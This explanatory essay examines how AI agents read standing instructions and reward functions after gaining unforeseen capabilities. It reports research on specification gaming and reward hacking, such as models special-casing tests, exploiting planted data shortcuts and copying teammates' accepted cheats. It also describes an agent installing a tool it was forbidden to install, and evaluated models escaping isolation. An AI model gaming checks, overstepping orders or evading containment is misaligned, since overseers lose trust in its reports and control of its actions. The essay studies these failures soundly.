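# Interpreting Standing Instructions Written Before an AI Agent Gained Unforeseen Capabilities

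## How new abilities change what an old instruction means

A standing instruction, such as "copy the finance team on every refund," is meant to govern many future actions rather than one. Employers write them for staff, legislatures write them for officials, and software developers now write them for AI systems, often in files that the system reads at the start of each session. The wording tends to stay the same for years while the people and machines that follow it change. When one of them gains an ability that the author never imagined, the same words can permit or require something new. Should the agent then follow the words, the purpose behind them, or only what the author could have had in mind?

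Much of the vocabulary comes from law, where a principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it follows. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American law on the subject, treats both principal and agent as persons, but the terms also apply easily to machines. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models names Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and end users as "principals".

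An agent's scope is the set of actions, resources and side effects that the principal has authorised. It usually extends only slightly beyond the wording of the instruction. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, gives the example of an order to repair some brakes. The order implicitly permits turning a socket wrench, but not opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology.

A capability assumption is an instruction's unstated premise about what the agent can or cannot do. Traffic law contains many of these. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) points out that the law limits how fast people may drive but not how high, because cars cannot fly. No legislature decided to permit driving at any height. Household orders also rely on such assumptions. *Fetch Some Soupmeat* (Eskridge, 1995) returns to a famous example by the jurist Francis Lieber, in which a housekeeper sends a servant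 out for soup meat. The order seems straightforward because the two share the same assumptions, and because those assumptions remain true while the servant is out.

### The invoice assistant

Suppose the owner of a small company has an AI assistant that can only draft emails. She tells it, "Deal with supplier invoices and don't bother me about anything under £500." This instruction is close to harmless because "deal with" can only mean writing a draft. She sends every email and makes every payment herself, so the worst mistake the assistant can make is a bad draft, which she deletes.

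Two years and several software updates later, the assistant can pay from the company's account, negotiate with suppliers and sign contracts, but the instruction hasn't changed. Read on its own, it now seems to authorize the assistant to spend money without anyone seeing, any number of times, as long as each item costs less than £500. The owner used to have to press send, which served as a check on errors. That check is gone, though nobody decided to remove it.

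Instructions do seem to go unrevised for long periods. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company-owned code repositories in which 73.8% of the AI configuration files had never changed after their first version. Xu and Wu also built 40 small projects where the instruction file specified one coding convention and the existing code used another. Two coding agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. One of them, Claude Code, pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. When the researchers added a single sentence giving the code precedence, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Claude Code, at least, had noticed the conflict but lacked a rule about which source to follow. However, the code had changed in these projects while the agents' abilities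 stayed fixed, so the experiment is only partly comparable to the invoice case.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that emphatic wording written for models that used their tools too rarely ("CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...") may make some later models use them too often. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reports that the company deleted over 80% of the standing text it gives Claude Code for its more advanced models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. The deleted text included a rule telling the model to write almost no comments in code, which made sense when the model's comments were often wrong.

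The available advice is mostly for authors to revise their old instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* treats a jump in capability as an occasion to re-evaluate which instructions and guardrails are still needed, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* strongly recommends auditing instruction files because the newer model is more sensitive to them. This is good advice, but it doesn't cover what the agent should do when the author hasn't yet revised the instructions or doesn't know that anything has changed.

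### Vagueness and changed minds

Plain vagueness is a different problem. When the owner spoke, it was already unclear whether a supplier's request for a deposit counts as an invoice and whether the £500 includes tax. A more careful sentence would have answered both questions.

Bennett Moses draws the line using two philosophers who meant different things by "open texture". H.L.A. Hart applied it to words like "vehicle", which clearly covers working cars but only doubtfully covers roller skates and toy cars. A thoughtful lawmaker can reduce that doubt by adding definitions. Waismann claimed that even the most careful wording cannot guard against everything that might happen in the future. The meaning of "finch", for example, seems clear until a finch spontaneously explodes. Her best example is "mother". Adoption aside, the woman who bore a child used to be, necessarily, its genetic mother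 as well, so a rule giving custody to the mother was clear. In vitro fertilisation made it possible for the word to refer to two women, even though whoever wrote the rule had not been careless. Similarly, "deal with" was clear while drafting was the only way of dealing with anything.

As far as anyone knows, the owner in the invoice case hasn't changed her mind either, and she has sent no later message. If she had written in March that the limit was now £200, that would be a second instruction. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, a later message supersedes an earlier one at the same level of authority if it contradicts it. *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, tests how agents handle such changes, with users who add or relax requirements partway through a task.

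One line of the *Model Spec* happens to bear on her situation. The *Model Spec* gives only a few reasons for ignoring an instruction, and one is that the instruction lies beyond the assistant's capabilities. If a model had to set aside an order last year for that reason, the order would take effect on the day of the upgrade, without anyone giving a new instruction.

### Three readings

Some notation helps. Write A0 for the actions that were feasible for the agent when the author wrote, and A1 for those feasible now. The new abilities add options and remove none, so A1 contains A0. The trouble is all in the difference, A1 \ A0, which for the assistant means paying, negotiating and signing. Let W be the set of actions that the words cover, whether or not anyone could perform them at the time. The three readings are then rules for choosing from A1:

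- **Literal:** take any action in A1 ∩ W, including acts that were impossible when the author wrote.
- **Purposive:** take the action in A1 that best serves the aim the author had in giving the instruction, with the words as evidence of that aim.
- **Conservative:** act freely only within A0 ∩ W, and ask before taking any action in A1 \ A0.

A0 stands in here for what the author could have contemplated. This is a simplification, because people can imagine things that nobody can yet do.

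Suppose three items arrive in the inbox: a routine stationery bill for £480, a £450 bill from a cleaner for a month the company has already paid for, and a software supplier's offer to cut its monthly charge from £60 to £45 if the company signs for three years.

Read literally, the instruction lets the assistant pay the stationer, and even pay the cleaner twice, since paying a bill is one way to deal with it. The assistant may also sign the software contract because each invoice will be for £45, even though signing commits the company to £1,620. The owner would hear about none of this, though she would hear about a £510 bill from a firm she has used for a decade.

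A purposive assistant first has to work out what she wanted, which was most likely to stop handling small matters herself without losing control of the money. It pays the stationer if the bill matches an order, and it queries the cleaner's bill. It takes the software contract to her, because £500 was presumably a rough marker for low stakes and £1,620 is above it.

The conservative assistant drafts three emails, as it would have two years ago. It also tells her that it can now make payments and asks whether she wants it to. Asking conflicts with "don't bother me" unless that clause, like the rest of her instruction, covers only what the assistant could do when she wrote it. On that reading, she waived questions about drafts but not about spending.

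The obvious objection to reading an old instruction literally is that every software update then gives the agent more authority without anyone saying so. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) compares this reading to the wish of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for because he could not list in advance every restriction he would have wanted.

The objection to the purposive reading is that the agent must guess the instruction's aim, and one aim often serves another. In Bennett Moses's example, a ban on vehicles in a park might be meant to reduce noise, which would please park users, which would help keep the ban's author in office. An agent that can choose which of these aims to follow can justify a wide range of actions. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) documents a case in which an agent had a general directive to be resourceful and a specific order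 not to install a certain tool. After reading some forwarded content, the agent installed the tool without waiting for permission, and later explained that the benefits "surely" cancelled the order.

One way to limit this is to apply the legal maxim that a specific provision overrides a general one, which would have settled the installation case. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adapts this maxim and other legal canons for reading the principles given to AI systems. Instruction writers can also state their reasons. Anthropic's general guide suggests telling a model to avoid ellipses because a speech engine will read the text aloud. This is much more useful than just saying "never use ellipses", because the model can work out what else a speech engine would have trouble reading.

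The conservative reading leaves useful abilities unused and takes up the principal's time with questions. It also depends on what counts as a new action, which is harder to define than the notation suggests. Bennett Moses (2003) observes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. If actions are described finely enough, every action is new, even sending an email through an updated mail program, while under a coarse description, paying an invoice is just more dealing with invoices. The prompt recommended in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* avoids this difficulty by not referring to newness. It has the model stop for the user only when the scope changes significantly, when the model is blocked, when the user must make a decision, or before an irreversible or destructive act. Under that prompt, the model would stop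 before signing a three-year contract, but it might or might not stop before paying a £480 bill.

### Permissions, prohibitions and goals

Reading an instruction narrowly is cautious when the instruction grants permission, though not for every kind of instruction. Suppose an instruction permits a set of actions P, and A0 is the set of actions the agent could take when the instruction was written. If the agent reads the instruction as covering only P ∩ A0, every new action remains unauthorised until somebody approves it.

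Reading an old instruction narrowly is cautious when it grants permission, but can give the agent more freedom when it prohibits something. Suppose the owner also told her assistant, back when it could only draft, "don't email the bank", because email was the only channel she could picture it using. Today it can log in to the bank's website. On a narrow reading, the rule forbids only emails, so the assistant may move money online. The cautious reading is the broad one, which forbids any dealings with the bank. If A0 is the set of actions the agent could originally take, A1 the set it can take now, and F the set the instruction forbids, then limiting the prohibition to F ∩ A0 leaves all of A1 \ A0 open. A conservative reading therefore has to limit the agent's actions, not just narrow the instruction's scope. If the instruction permits a set P, the agent acts freely only in A0 ∩ P; if it forbids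 F, the agent acts freely only in A0 \ F. In both cases, it waits for the owner's answer before taking new actions.

Broad prohibitions can also fit new technology badly. Bennett Moses imagines silent "bubble cars" that bounce harmlessly off whatever they hit. A ban on driving through the park would keep them out for no reason, but might not cover noisy "hover cars" that fly over it. Nor is it always safe to read a prohibition broadly. Doing so is cautious if the forbidden act is dangerous, but not if the act is a safeguard. "Don't bother me about anything under £500" forbids asking, so the more broadly the assistant reads it, the less the owner finds out.

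Goals are the worst case, because a goal has no edge of its own. Told to "keep costs down", an agent looks for the feasible action with the lowest cost c(a). Since A1 contains A0,

min c(a) over A1 ≤ min c(a) over A0,

and whenever the inequality is strict, the cheapest option is something the agent could not do before. The limits of A0 were the only fence. While the assistant could only draft, its best move was a polite email asking for a discount. With the power to cancel contracts, it can do what Raghavan and Schneier worry about and cut costs by ending an essential emergency service. Machine-learning researchers call it specification gaming when a system satisfies its stated objective in a way the author did not intend, and here it takes no change of wording, only more room to act.

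Replacing a rule with its purpose can keep it from going out of date, but a purpose general enough to last gives little guidance. Bennett Moses illustrates this with a rule that every vehicle must have anti-lock brakes. Setting a maximum stopping distance instead would avoid favouring one kind of brake, but it would still wrongly prohibit a future car that stops slowly and hurts nobody. She makes the rule more general until it requires everyone to act so as to preserve human life. That rule will never go out of date, but it gives a car manufacturer almost no guidance and doesn't specify how to weigh life against every other goal.

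### Why court cases are useful

Courts have long faced this problem when applying old laws to new technology. Bennett Moses traces it from railways through computers to in vitro fertilisation. Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw*, likewise argue that studying one technology at a time hides how often the same legal questions recur. They define technology as tools and techniques that extend human capability. By that definition, an AI assistant with its first bank login is in much the same position as a railway company with its first locomotive.

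A reported case also records the exact words in dispute, the arguments on both sides, and a decision with reasons that later judges may have criticised, all of which accounts of AI incidents often lack. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that the general tools of the common law, all older than the technologies in question, are the most powerful means available for governing technological change. Legal theory also has versions of the three readings. Lessig (1993), in *Fidelity in Translation*, defends something close to the purposive reading for constitutions. He argues that if meaning depends on both text and context, a faithful reader may have to change the reading when the context changes, as a translator changes the words to keep the sense. Balkin (2020), discussing Lessig's later work, describes the awkward result that courts can end up with doctrines that may have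 no basis in the text.

The court cases should be read with care because they are a skewed sample. Most new devices fit old rules without trouble and never reach a judge, so the judgments make the problem look more common than it is. Judges also rule after the event, often on words written by people who have since died or by a legislature of several hundred people with no single intention. The invoice assistant, by contrast, acts before any harm is done and can usually ask its principal what an instruction means.

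## Reward functions that fail when the agent becomes more capable

OpenAI trained an AI agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and drove in circles, timing each lap to hit them as they came back. Although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race, the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

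The agent had learned by reinforcement learning. It tried actions, received a numerical reward, and shifted towards whatever had earned more. The reward function, the formula that computes this number, is a standing instruction with no words to interpret and nobody to ask what it means. Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they use a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for it. Many researchers call specification gaming "reward hacking", though some keep that term for what happens during training.

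The score measured racing progress fairly well as long as the player could do little except follow the course, because such a player hits more targets by getting further. Circling in the lagoon to hit targets takes better timing than such a player has. DeepMind (2020) explains that the reward for hitting targets had changed the optimal policy, the behaviour that earns the most reward, from racing to going in circles. The reward was therefore wrong from the start, but a less skilled agent would not have exposed the mistake. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces misspecified rewards partly to users' incorrect beliefs about the agent, meaning their assumptions about its capabilities.

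As with the order to keep costs down, having more options can raise the best available score but never lower it, while the true reward, meaning what the designer wanted, may not rise. But here the agent need not gain any new physical moves. The boat could always turn in a circle, and the agent's new ability was finding out that circling raised the score.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether reward functions fail as agents become more capable, using nine proxy rewards in four simulated settings. They trained each agent only on the proxy, then scored its behaviour by the true reward.

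In the traffic setting, the agent controls the acceleration of a few cars among others that follow a standard model of human driving. In the COVID setting, it decides each day whether to raise, lower or keep the level of social-distancing rules for a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. In the third setting, it doses insulin every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the agent flies a plane over a river.

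Some of the proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured a different quantity from the one that mattered, such as average speed instead of commute time, or measured the right quantity in only part of the system. Pan and colleagues then varied the number of parameters in the agent's neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude, with these results:

| Setting | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
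|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too small a health cost | No | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
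| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues use the term "phase transitions" for sudden drops in true reward as model size increases. The agent behaves acceptably up to some model size, but larger models switch to a different strategy that sharply raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

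Model size is a crude measure of capability, so the researchers also varied training time, precision of control, and quality of information. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweights smooth movement first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward, although increasing model size had not caused this failure with the same proxy. In the traffic setting, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward roughly unchanged but reduced the true reward. More virus testing gave the COVID agent better information but slightly reduced the true reward.

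Two of the five failures depend heavily on what the researchers declared the true reward to be, which makes them easier to dispute than the traffic failures. The larger COVID agent imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It failed because the true reward also counted the political damage from restricting people before they can see a reason for it. The larger insulin agent lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which is a failure only for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. A doctor might well prefer this agent, even though it was classed as misaligned.

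### The car that would not merge

In the clearest example, cars from a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed, which sounds like the same thing. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there.

An example with invented numbers shows how stopping on the ramp can increase the proxy reward, average speed. Suppose 19 human drivers are on the highway and the agent controls one car on the ramp. If the agent merges, all 20 cars travel at 25 metres per second, so the average speed is 25. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 30 and it travels at 0, so the average is (19 × 30 + 0) / 20 = 28.5, which is 14% higher.

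Over a stretch of 3,000 metres, every trip lasts 120 seconds if the ramp car merges. If it stops, 19 trips last 100 seconds and its own lasts T seconds, for an average commute of (1,900 + T) / 20. This average exceeds 120 seconds once T passes 500, and the stopped car may wait far longer than that. Average speed and average commute time rank the two outcomes differently because a stopped car adds only one zero to the average speed, while its delay can grow without limit.

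The trick also depends on how many cars are on the highway. With n cars, stopping raises the average speed only if 30n / (n + 1) is greater than 25, so n must be above 5. A designer who tested the reward on a quiet road would not have seen the problem.

Testing a reward function on a weak agent gives false reassurance. Pan and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between proxy and true reward in most of their cases, including some where stronger agents went on to exploit the difference between the two. They also found no reliable way to detect such exploitation. They tested several detectors that compared an unknown policy with a trusted one, and each scored below 60% on at least one task, compared with 50% for guessing.

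Capability did not always hurt. In one Riverraid variant, the proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger models flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their scores rose as well. (Some of the agents did discover a bug that froze the plane safely at the start of the level.)

### Do stronger language models cheat more?

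This result is nearly five years old and comes from small networks that each learned a single task. Language models have since produced similar curves. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reinforcement learning of language models, two models began cheating as their true reward levelled off, and two others did so as it dropped.

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as models grew, but later evidence is mixed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in standard programming benchmarks to contradict the written specification and told models that the specification took priority, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the best performer tested, cheated on 54% of one set of realistic software repairs. However, the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

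In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They gave coding agents 30 large programming jobs, with visible tests that checked features one at a time and hidden tests that combined them. They measured reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one, and this gap was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. A model that honestly builds two features but can't get them to work together also shows a gap, so some of the improvement is probably just better engineering. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports less hacking in larger models, though the best combination of model size and reward design still had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

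How a model acquired its ability also seems to matter. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings that ranged from coding to customer service. The training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. They note that some of the models without this training had trouble getting far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

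Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in text games and then made the games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most models used the shortcuts more often as the games became harder to win honestly. A stronger model on a fixed task has less need to cheat but is better able to, so it could cheat more or less often than a weaker one. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also calls the results mixed. It is safer to conclude from the traffic experiment only that good behaviour from a weak agent is poor evidence that the reward function is sound.

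### Misreading and disregard

Unlike the boat, a language model can read a standing instruction and often describe what its author wanted, which makes it possible to ask whether a failure was a misunderstanding.

Let I be the set of actions the author meant to allow, and Î the agent's estimate of I. An agent misreads the instruction if it takes an action that is in Î but not in I. It disregards the author's intent if it takes an action that is in neither set.

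The boat doesn't fit either definition well, because it had only a score and no estimate of what anyone wanted. In practice it belongs with the misreadings, since better information about the intended goal would have helped. OpenAI suggested using human demonstrations or a small amount of human feedback. Inverse reward design goes further and treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted.

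In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, attributes the reward hacking in its tests to misalignment, because the language models were aware that their cheating was not in line with what users intended and cheated anyway. METR also measured the rate of cheating under five versions of a prompt, which Rogero reprints. The rate was 80% with the original wording and did not change when "Please do not cheat" was added. It fell to 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and also with a long explanation that Alzheimer's researchers would be relying on the work.

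The remaining version said, "Please solve this task only using methods the task's designer likely intended." This nearly orders the model to adopt the purposive reading, yet the hacking rate was 95%. All the figures are multiples of five, which suggests few runs per prompt, so the rise from 80% may be noise. Even so, they give little sign that the model had merely lacked a rule of interpretation. The rates are also far from typical. *EvilGenie* (2025) cites METR's later finding that GPT-5 hacked in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%.

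A model's account of its own conduct is imperfect evidence of disregard. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A model that has persuaded itself of a convenient interpretation falls somewhere between the two definitions.

Clarifying the instruction is a better test of whether the agent misunderstood it, because clearer wording should fix a misunderstanding. Zhong and colleagues tried this on programming puzzles whose tests contradicted each other. Under a loose prompt, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time. The rate fell to 1% under the strictest prompt, which told the model to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not shape its code to pass. Much of that cheating looks like a misreading, or at least an unresolved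 conflict between instructions. On more realistic software repairs, though, a similar change of wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, found an even smaller effect. They asked seven agents to build prediction models from data that contained a planted shortcut, such as records of the same customer or device in both the training set and the public test set. An agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it, which raised its public score but would fail on new customers. When they had no warning against this, the agents exploited the shortcuts in 60.2% of runs. That figure is open to dispute because the prompt stated that the goal was to get the best score, and using repeated customers is arguably a reasonable way to do that. But when the researchers added a rule that warned against such shortcuts by name, the rate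 was still 54.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether its method was valid in 34.7% of the runs in which it cheated, but submitted the result anyway.

### When a colleague's cheating looks like permission

An agent may also know the rule but come to believe that it no longer applies. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that no correct solution could pass. Every prompt forbade bypassing the tests or writing special code for their inputs, and told the agent to write ABORT and explain if it could not complete the task.

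When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, from which agents learned that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone but read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not read it. Once the file had entries, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

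Some agents said they copied because the checker accepted it. They treated the checker's acceptance as the principal's approval, as if the invoice assistant had concluded that its owner didn't mind duplicate payments because the bank had processed one. That would be a mistake about who can change the rules, and telling agents that the file carries no authority should correct it. Vaid tried something similar with a header stating that the record was for information only. Cheating by one older model, gpt-4.1, fell from 86% to 80%. Admitting that the test was faulty worked better, reducing the rate to 44%.

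Permission can't be the whole explanation, because rejected cheats spread too. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid's other explanation is that a teammate's code gives the agent a method for cheating. If so, the agent has gained an ability between one task and the next, without a software update or a change to its instructions.

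Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings from honest teammates helped a great deal if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that carried no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 was shown an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid used only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates are weak evidence of how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary use.

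### What a rule of interpretation can fix

A better rule for interpreting instructions improves the agent's estimate of what the author wanted, which is enough to correct a misreading. It doesn't help if the agent already understood what the author wanted but acted otherwise. The choice between literal, purposive and conservative readings hardly matters for such an agent, because it won't reliably follow any of them.

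Giving the agent an acceptable way to fail helps in some of these cases. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for human intervention, GPT-5's cheating on the software repairs dropped from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This option lets a model ask a human, as it would under the conservative reading. But most of Vaid's agents still copied an accepted cheat, even though all of them had the ABORT option.

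Removing the opportunity to cheat is more dependable. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, but performance on the ordinary version of the benchmark also fell. Making the tests read-only preserved performance but still left room for special-casing. Hiding the tests serves the same purpose as the send button in the invoice assistant example, and it works only while the agent can't get around the barrier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July 2026 models undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

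## A robot that meets terrain its designer never considered

Alice, an engineer, wants a robot that can find its own way to a target. She expects it to cross dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalises grass. The robot does well in her tests. Then it goes to work somewhere with lava, which her reward function has no term for, and the shortest route runs through the lava.

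*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses this story to introduce a method for reading a reward function outside the setting its designer wrote it for. A robot that takes the reward literally drives into the lava. Under inverse reward design, the robot treats the reward as evidence about what Alice wanted in the settings she had in mind. The reward is no evidence about lava, because she would have written the same function whether or not she objected to lava. If the robot also plans cautiously, it goes around the lava. This is a formal version of the conservative reading, except that the robot never asks Alice anything.

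### What the reward function is evidence of

The method describes a route ξ by a list of feature counts φ(ξ), such as the number of grass cells it crosses. It scores the route by multiplying each count by a weight and adding up the results, which gives w·φ(ξ). Alice's written reward is one list of weights, w̃. The robot doesn't know the weights she really cares about, so it considers many candidates w and estimates how probable each one is:

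P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

The left side is the posterior, the probability that w is what Alice wants, given that she wrote w̃ for the world M̃. The other symbols mean the following:

- M̃ is the world Alice had in mind, including the moves open to the robot and what each one does.
- φ̃ is the list of feature counts that the robot collects on average when it follows w̃ in M̃. The product w·φ̃ is therefore how good that behaviour would be if w were the true reward.
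- β is how competent a designer the robot takes Alice to be. With β at zero, her choice of reward carries no information.
- Z̃(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) over the behaviour that every other reward she could have written would have produced. Dividing by it stops a candidate from looking probable merely because it gives every route a high score.
- P(w) is the prior, the probability the robot gave to w before it saw Alice's reward.

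M̃ contains no lava, so the lava count is zero whatever Alice writes. Take two candidates that agree on everything except lava, where w₁ has a weight of −10 per cell and w₂ has a weight of 0. They have the same w·φ̃ and the same Z̃(w), and everything cancels except the prior:

P(w₁ | w̃, M̃) / P(w₂ | w̃, M̃) = P(w₁) / P(w₂)

The robot's estimate of how bad lava is stays exactly where it was before Alice wrote anything.

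Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret ordinary speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. An omission is informative when the speaker had a reason to mention what was left out. Alice had no reason to mention lava, so the robot can't infer from her silence what she would want it to do there.

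### Planning for the worst case

The robot still has to choose a route, and averaging over the candidates can send it into the lava. Suppose it loses 1 point per step. One route takes six steps and crosses two lava cells, while a detour takes ten steps over dirt. The robot assigns a 10% probability to losing another 10 points per lava cell and a 90% probability to losing nothing extra. On average, the short route scores −6 − (0.1 × 20) = −8 and the detour scores −10, so the robot takes the short route.

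Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of candidates w₁, w₂, ... from the posterior and pick the route whose worst score is highest:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of [ min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ) ]

The short route's worst score is −26, so the robot takes the detour. The researchers got better results by taking the worst case separately at each step. For each kind of terrain, the sample then needs only one candidate that penalises it, and no single candidate has to get every kind right.

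A worst-case rule also needs a reference point, because scores only have meaning relative to one another. If the robot measures everything against one particular option, it will abandon that option only for one that is better under every candidate in its sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as a defect when the reference point is arbitrary. But if the reference point is the agent's old routine, the rule is nearly the same as the conservative reading, since the agent keeps to that routine unless a change is better under every plausible account of its principal's aims. Of the three reference points the researchers tried, the robot's typical behaviour in training worked best.

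### Lavaland

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which a simulated robot moves in four directions. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

The experiment had four versions. In the simplest, the robot could identify lava, but the researchers drew the written reward at random, so the weight it gave lava was arbitrary. Another version imitated reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test maps one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot relying on the second sensor would head for lava as if it were the target.

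The two harder versions had no label for lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, whose typical values depended on the terrain. In one version, the designer fitted a reward directly to those numbers, using samples of dirt, grass and target cells. In the other, she trained a classifier to sort cells into those three kinds and based the reward on its output.

One robot maximised the written reward. Two others used inverse reward design with different approximations of Z̃(w), since computing it exactly would mean planning a route for every reward Alice could have written. The researchers measured how often each robot touched lava.

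The robots using inverse reward design touched lava much less often than the literal robot, and in the two simple versions they avoided it reliably. The results were similar when the reward used the 50 numbers directly. The classifier version was much harder for all the robots. A classifier that has only the labels dirt, grass and target must label lava as one of the three, so the robot may start planning with no sign that the terrain is new. An AI agent could make the same mistake by classifying a three-year contract as "dealing with invoices".

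Lavaland is an easy test for a cautious robot because lava is the only unfamiliar terrain on the map, and it is always bad. A robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would have done just as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. They also chose their planning method after a preliminary comparison on the two simple versions, which probably makes the results look a little better than they should.

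### From new terrain to new actions

Only the terrain changes in Lavaland. The robot keeps the same four moves, so the experiments don't show how the method handles new abilities. The extension to new actions below is an inference from the mathematics, not a result that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reported.

It needs little new formalism, because M̃ already includes the actions that the designer expected the agent to have. Those actions express the capability assumption mathematically. When the owner told the invoice assistant to deal with invoices, it could only draft emails, so M̃ contains drafting but not paying. A feature that counts the assistant's payments is therefore zero in M̃ however the owner phrases her instruction, just as the lava count was zero for Alice. The same instruction could have come from an owner who would be delighted for the assistant to pay small bills or from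 one who would be appalled.

The assistant's record doesn't help much either. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) models agents that discover new options as they learn. When such an agent discovers an action, it can infer that it never took that action before. If the owner has had no complaints for two years, that is evidence about the assistant's drafts but not about how it would handle payments.

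The analogy is imperfect. Caution is easier for the assistant, which can nearly always leave a new ability unused and carry on drafting, while lava might block every route to the robot's target. But an owner who chooses a phrase as broad as "deal with" may like to delegate, and a weight that researchers drew at random gives no such evidence.

The mathematics also separates estimating what the author wanted from acting cautiously, which the conservative reading combines. The posterior is an estimate of what the author wanted, the same thing a purposive reader tries to work out. The caution comes entirely from the worst-case planning. An agent could keep the posterior and plan less cautiously. For small payments it probably should, because a bank transfer always has some conceivable bad outcome, and a strict worst-case planner might never make one.

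### The price of acting, asking and holding back

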